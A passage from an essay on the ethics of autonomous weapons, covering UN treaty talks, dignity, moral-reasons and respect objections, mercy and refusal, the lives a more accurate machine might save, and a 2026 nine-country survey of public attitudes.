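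Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026. In den Bosch had already said in March, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that states would realistically miss that deadline. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that only a month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. It still wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

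A vote in the General Assembly needs only a majority, so the states that want a treaty could try to write one there or outside the UN, as others did with landmines. The countries that make the most advanced weapons might well refuse to join. Until states agree on a treaty, the operator's guidance comes from the existing law of war, her own country's rules and whatever her unit tells her about the weapon.

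## Must a person make the decision to kill?

In the Geneva talks, governments mostly defended human control as a way to keep attacks lawful. If machines came to obey the law of war better than people do, the same reasoning would favour removing the operator. Some philosophers and lawyers think a person should make the decision to kill even then. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) cites a Red Cross distinction between objections that depend on the technology's limits and ethical objections that would apply however good the technology became.

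We can test the ethical objections by changing the case of the white van. Suppose the driver is a combatant on his way to attack a village, so killing him is lawful. The weapon that selects him makes fewer mistakes than a human crew would, and the commander who launched it will answer for any mistakes, so there is no responsibility gap like the one Sparrow described in 2007. If nobody decided that this particular man should die, has anyone wronged him? Would he have a weaker complaint if an operator had spent eight seconds approving the weapon's choice?

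### Does dignity require deliberation?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, both thought that letting a machine decide to kill someone would wrong that person. Asaro argued in 2012, drawing on the idea of due process, that nobody may take a life arbitrarily and that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in that case. Heyns added that a machine reduces its victim to data, and that the victim cannot appeal to anyone's humanity because nobody is there. Amoroso and Tamburrini demand, out of the same concern, that a human moral agent take part in decisions about people's lives.

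A comparison with courts shows why the view that a person must make the decision to kill is persuasive. Suppose software judged guilt more accurately than juries do, and a court let it sentence a man to death without anyone looking at his case. Many of us would object, even if he was guilty and the sentence was the usual one, because he was entitled to have someone consider his case.

But enemy soldiers have no right to a hearing. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and others reply to the dignity argument that ordinary weapons involve no more deliberation about their victims than autonomous ones would. A mine kills whoever steps on it, and the crew of a long-range missile may know nothing about the people they target except their coordinates. If dignity requires someone to deliberate about each victim, then most artillery fire violates it too. Asaro could answer that an officer at least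 deliberated about the barrage, but the commander who launches an autonomous weapon can also deliberate about where to send it and what it may attack.

The operator who has eight seconds to decide does little for the driver's dignity. Suppose a judge signs 300 death warrants in an afternoon from a computer's list, without considering any of the cases. If dignity requires deliberation, her approval does not meet that requirement, and neither would the twenty-second checks that sources described in Gaza. A general who spends a week deciding whether to send an autonomous weapon against one armoured column may well think harder about the people in it than the operator does about the driver.

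Asaro's argument was persuasive because it required someone to consider the man's case. A defender of the dignity argument could say that dignity requires only a human choice, however quick, and the operator does make one. But it is hard to see what the man gains from a choice by someone who did not consider his case.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to autonomous weapons on different grounds. (Strawser is the philosopher who argued that armies have a duty to use drones.) *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that they thought existing objections relied on shortcomings that better technology might remove. They argue that even a machine that always chose the right target would not choose it for the right reasons, because it cannot have moral reasons at all.

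Purves and his co-authors support this with two imaginary soldiers. One hates people of a certain race and joins a just war in order to kill them, but he attacks only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who also follows the rules, though other people's lives mean nothing to him. Neither kills anyone he should not, but we would be uneasy about an army that had a policy of recruiting such people. Purves and his co-authors think a machine is like the sociopath.

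They think such a machine's lack of moral reasons always counts against using it, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this. They also accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the new mine would choose whom to kill. They still think the new mine would be better at sparing civilians. But it is strange that the ability to spare civilians should create a new objection, since an ordinary mine has no moral reasons either.

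It seems more natural to look for the reasons in the people who use the weapon. If Lundgren and Wood are right that machines only execute processes, a commander who sends one to stop an attack on a village acts for a good reason, to protect the villagers. An operator who then approves each target adds little.

If it matters that the machine has no reasons, the operator has to supply one, and eight seconds may be enough time to do so. Her reason may be that she believes the driver is a combatant, relying on software that is usually right about this as a pilot relies on radar. But if she presses the key because the box is green and her shift is nearly over, she has not supplied the reason that the machine lacks.

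Her colleagues may have worse reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022), a reply to Purves and his co-authors, argues that it is better to send weapons that cannot act for the wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, preferring human soldiers for their reasons makes sense only if we idealise them. The argument is convincing if the alternative to the weapon is a racist soldier, but less convincing if the alternative is a conscientious one, whom we might reasonably prefer to a machine. However, an army cannot always tell which kind of soldier it is sending.

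### Respect between enemies

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to someone intentionally, even in war, we must aim at him as a person. On this view, the act should show an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise this. When a soldier asks whether the man in front of her is a combatant, she acknowledges that he might have a right not to be attacked. If a machine launches the attack, it seems that nobody has asked whether he is a combatant or decided whether he should live.

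But Sparrow thinks this argument succeeds only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the officer who launches it kills people with it, and the relation Nagel describes can hold between her and them. She does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away.

Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet we treat it as a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. He thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar contempt. He considers this enough to justify a treaty banning such weapons, though he concedes that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than the weapons' critics might like.

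In *Robots and Respect*, a reply to a paper of the same title, Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They also suggest that if an army is permitted to send soldiers, sending a machine that would kill fewer civilians is consistent with respect. Both had helped to make the argument about reasons, so they are not simply enthusiasts for these weapons. In a later paper with Michael Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they note that many people find the idea of machines killing humans grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human combatant kills them.

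The operator who sees only a box and a number has hardly any relation with the driver. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon at soldiers she has watched across a valley all morning has a closer relation with them. But on Sparrow's argument from convention, the operator's approval might be enough to show respect, because conventions often require only a gesture. A few words at a burial can show respect for the dead even if the chaplain is thinking about something else. But if everyone knew that operators approved targets without looking, their approval would probably stop expressing respect.

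### The chance not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, and an autonomous weapon that identified him as one would have fired.

Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist, thinks it is worth keeping the possibility that a soldier will spare a lawful target, out of pity or because the killing seems pointless. A machine follows its targeting rules. Someone could program it to spare a man who is holding up his trousers, for example, but nobody would think of that beforehand.

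The ability to refuse matters even more if the orders are criminal. A government that wants to fire on a crowd has to find soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse. With autonomous weapons, it would not need willing soldiers to do the shooting. This is a good reason to worry about armies of such weapons even if they make very few mistakes, because they could carry out an ordered massacre without mistaking their targets.

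The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh considers the related objection that the moment of firing is the last chance to reconsider, so an army that leaves the decision to a machine abdicates responsibility. He thinks using such a weapon is sometimes ethical, and that we could build robots to enforce the law without human biases. That might be attractive if the law is just and the people who program the robots want to follow it, but the robots would also enforce an unjust law without reluctance.

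Many crews cannot recall an ordinary missile after launch either, but it usually lands within minutes. An autonomous weapon may search for hours, and in that time its targets may surrender or become too badly hurt to fight. Sparrow points out that it may be very hard for a computer to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. A ship that is barely afloat may also look the same on radar as one that can still fight.

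Even a hurried operator has some power to refuse to kill, but she needs to see something that might move her to use it. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran. The operator sees only a score of 87%. An army that wanted to leave room for mercy would have to show her the man she is targeting and give her time to look at him.

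Mercy can also have bad effects. The driver she spares may go on to attack the village, and she may feel pity more readily for people who look like her. These objections are not decisive, but they make it harder to claim that the freedom to refuse always makes war more humane.

### The lives a better machine would save

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has argued that robots may eventually fight more ethically than people. In Sparrow's summary of the argument, robots have no fear or anger that could lead them to commit crimes, and they lack the cognitive biases that distort human decisions. They can also take greater risks to confirm a target, and may have better sensors and combine information faster.

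According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, his evidence that people behave badly in war comes mainly from a 2006 study by the US Army's medical command. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), cites research suggesting that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. These alarming figures measure willingness to report a crime, not how often soldiers commit one. They also cannot show that a machine would do better. A robot's records might not solve the reporting problem either, because an army could keep them secret if they were embarrassing.

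Sparrow accepts Arkin's case in part, agreeing that machines may become more reliable than people at identifying submarines, aircraft or tanks in a limited area, but not at identifying insurgents in a city. He also objects to judging machines against the average soldier. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that others kill three. Sparrow argues that we can reasonably demand perfection of soldiers even though they seldom achieve it. But if an army sends out a machine that it expects to make such mistakes, he thinks it can defend this only by counting deaths.

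Sparrow is right about negligence. But an army choosing between soldiers and a machine knows that some of its soldiers will kill civilians too, even if it cannot say which soldiers will. If the machine would kill fewer civilians, the army needs a reason for accepting the additional deaths that using soldiers would cause.

Suppose each force would attack 1,000 people. With human approval 30 of them would be civilians, and with the machine alone 20 would be. Keeping the operator therefore costs ten innocent lives, and it means that none of the 1,000 dies by a machine's choice. Let *d* be the additional wrong of dying that way, as a fraction of the wrong of killing an innocent person. If we simply add up the wrongs, keeping the operator is better when:

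30 < 20 + 1,000 × *d*

So *d* has to exceed only 1%. It is doubtful that we should add up wrongs in this way, though, even if the condition looks easy to satisfy. Slight indignities may never amount to ten deaths, however many people suffer them. And one of the ten civilians could ask why she should die so that enemy soldiers can have a person approve their deaths, which would be hard to answer well if the approval took eight seconds.

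Requiring a human decision for the sake of dignity conflicts with saving lives only if the operator makes the results worse. If she approves everything, the machine's mistakes stay the same, and her review causes no additional deaths unless the delay is dangerous. If she catches more errors than she adds, fewer people are wrongfully killed.

Some supporters of these weapons appeal to what civilians want. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that this preference is not meaningful consent, because people were choosing between two threats they might have done nothing to bring on themselves. He is right that their preference does not make either threat permissible, but it is still good evidence about which one is worse for them.

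*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing such weapons and not to ban them yet, but it does not claim that armies should use them all things considered. Someone could accept both this and the argument about right reasons, since Purves and his co-authors allow that fewer mistakes might outweigh their objection. The paper's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the view that machines must never decide to kill.

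### What people in nine countries think

Sparrow's appeal to convention depends on what people actually think, which a survey can help to establish. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. They rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), and separately said how far they agreed with statements about autonomous weapons. These are average answers in eight of the countries (the ninth was China):

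| Country | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
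| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In all nine countries, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and liked the fully autonomous lethal system least. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. In the countries in the table, it scored lower than the lethal system with a human involved, by 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

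The last two columns are hard to reconcile. On average, people agreed strongly that machines should never decide life and death without human control, yet in seven of these eight countries they leaned towards accepting a machine that does. The wording may explain some of this. A "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" may bring to mind tanks crossing a border. People might have answered differently about a drone hunting individuals. The two averages also come partly from different people, since about a third of the French respondents did not rate the autonomous system. Some people may also sincerely hold the principle but make exceptions when their own country is under attack.

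The results only partly support Sparrow. People showed real unease, and most agreed that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, which fits his view. But their ratings of an actual use do not suggest widespread revulsion, and those ratings depended less on principle than he might expect. In a follow-up analysis, people who objected to lethal autonomy in principle rated the autonomous system lower (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), but a belief that AI benefits society was over four times as strong a predictor (0.74). If many people accept the weapon because they like AI in general, their answers are weak evidence of what they think respect for an enemy requires.

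Jungherr and colleagues did not survey people in Ukraine, Russia or Israel. If respect depends on shared understandings, the understandings of the people these weapons would target also matter. Even a clear convention against the weapons would be a fairly weak reason to let more civilians die. A government can learn from the survey what its voters will tolerate, but a majority could be mistaken about whether a machine's choice wrongs the driver of the van.

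The survey also did not specify how long a person would have to consider the AI's suggestions, so we cannot tell whether respondents wanted someone to deliberate or just to be present. Jungherr and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the amount of human oversight and what happens on the battlefield. One experiment could describe the same strike to three groups, telling the first that the operator has two hours to decide, the second that the operator has eight seconds, and the third that there is no operator. If people objected to the eight-second approval almost as much as to having no operator, that would suggest they want the operator to deliberate and not just press the key.
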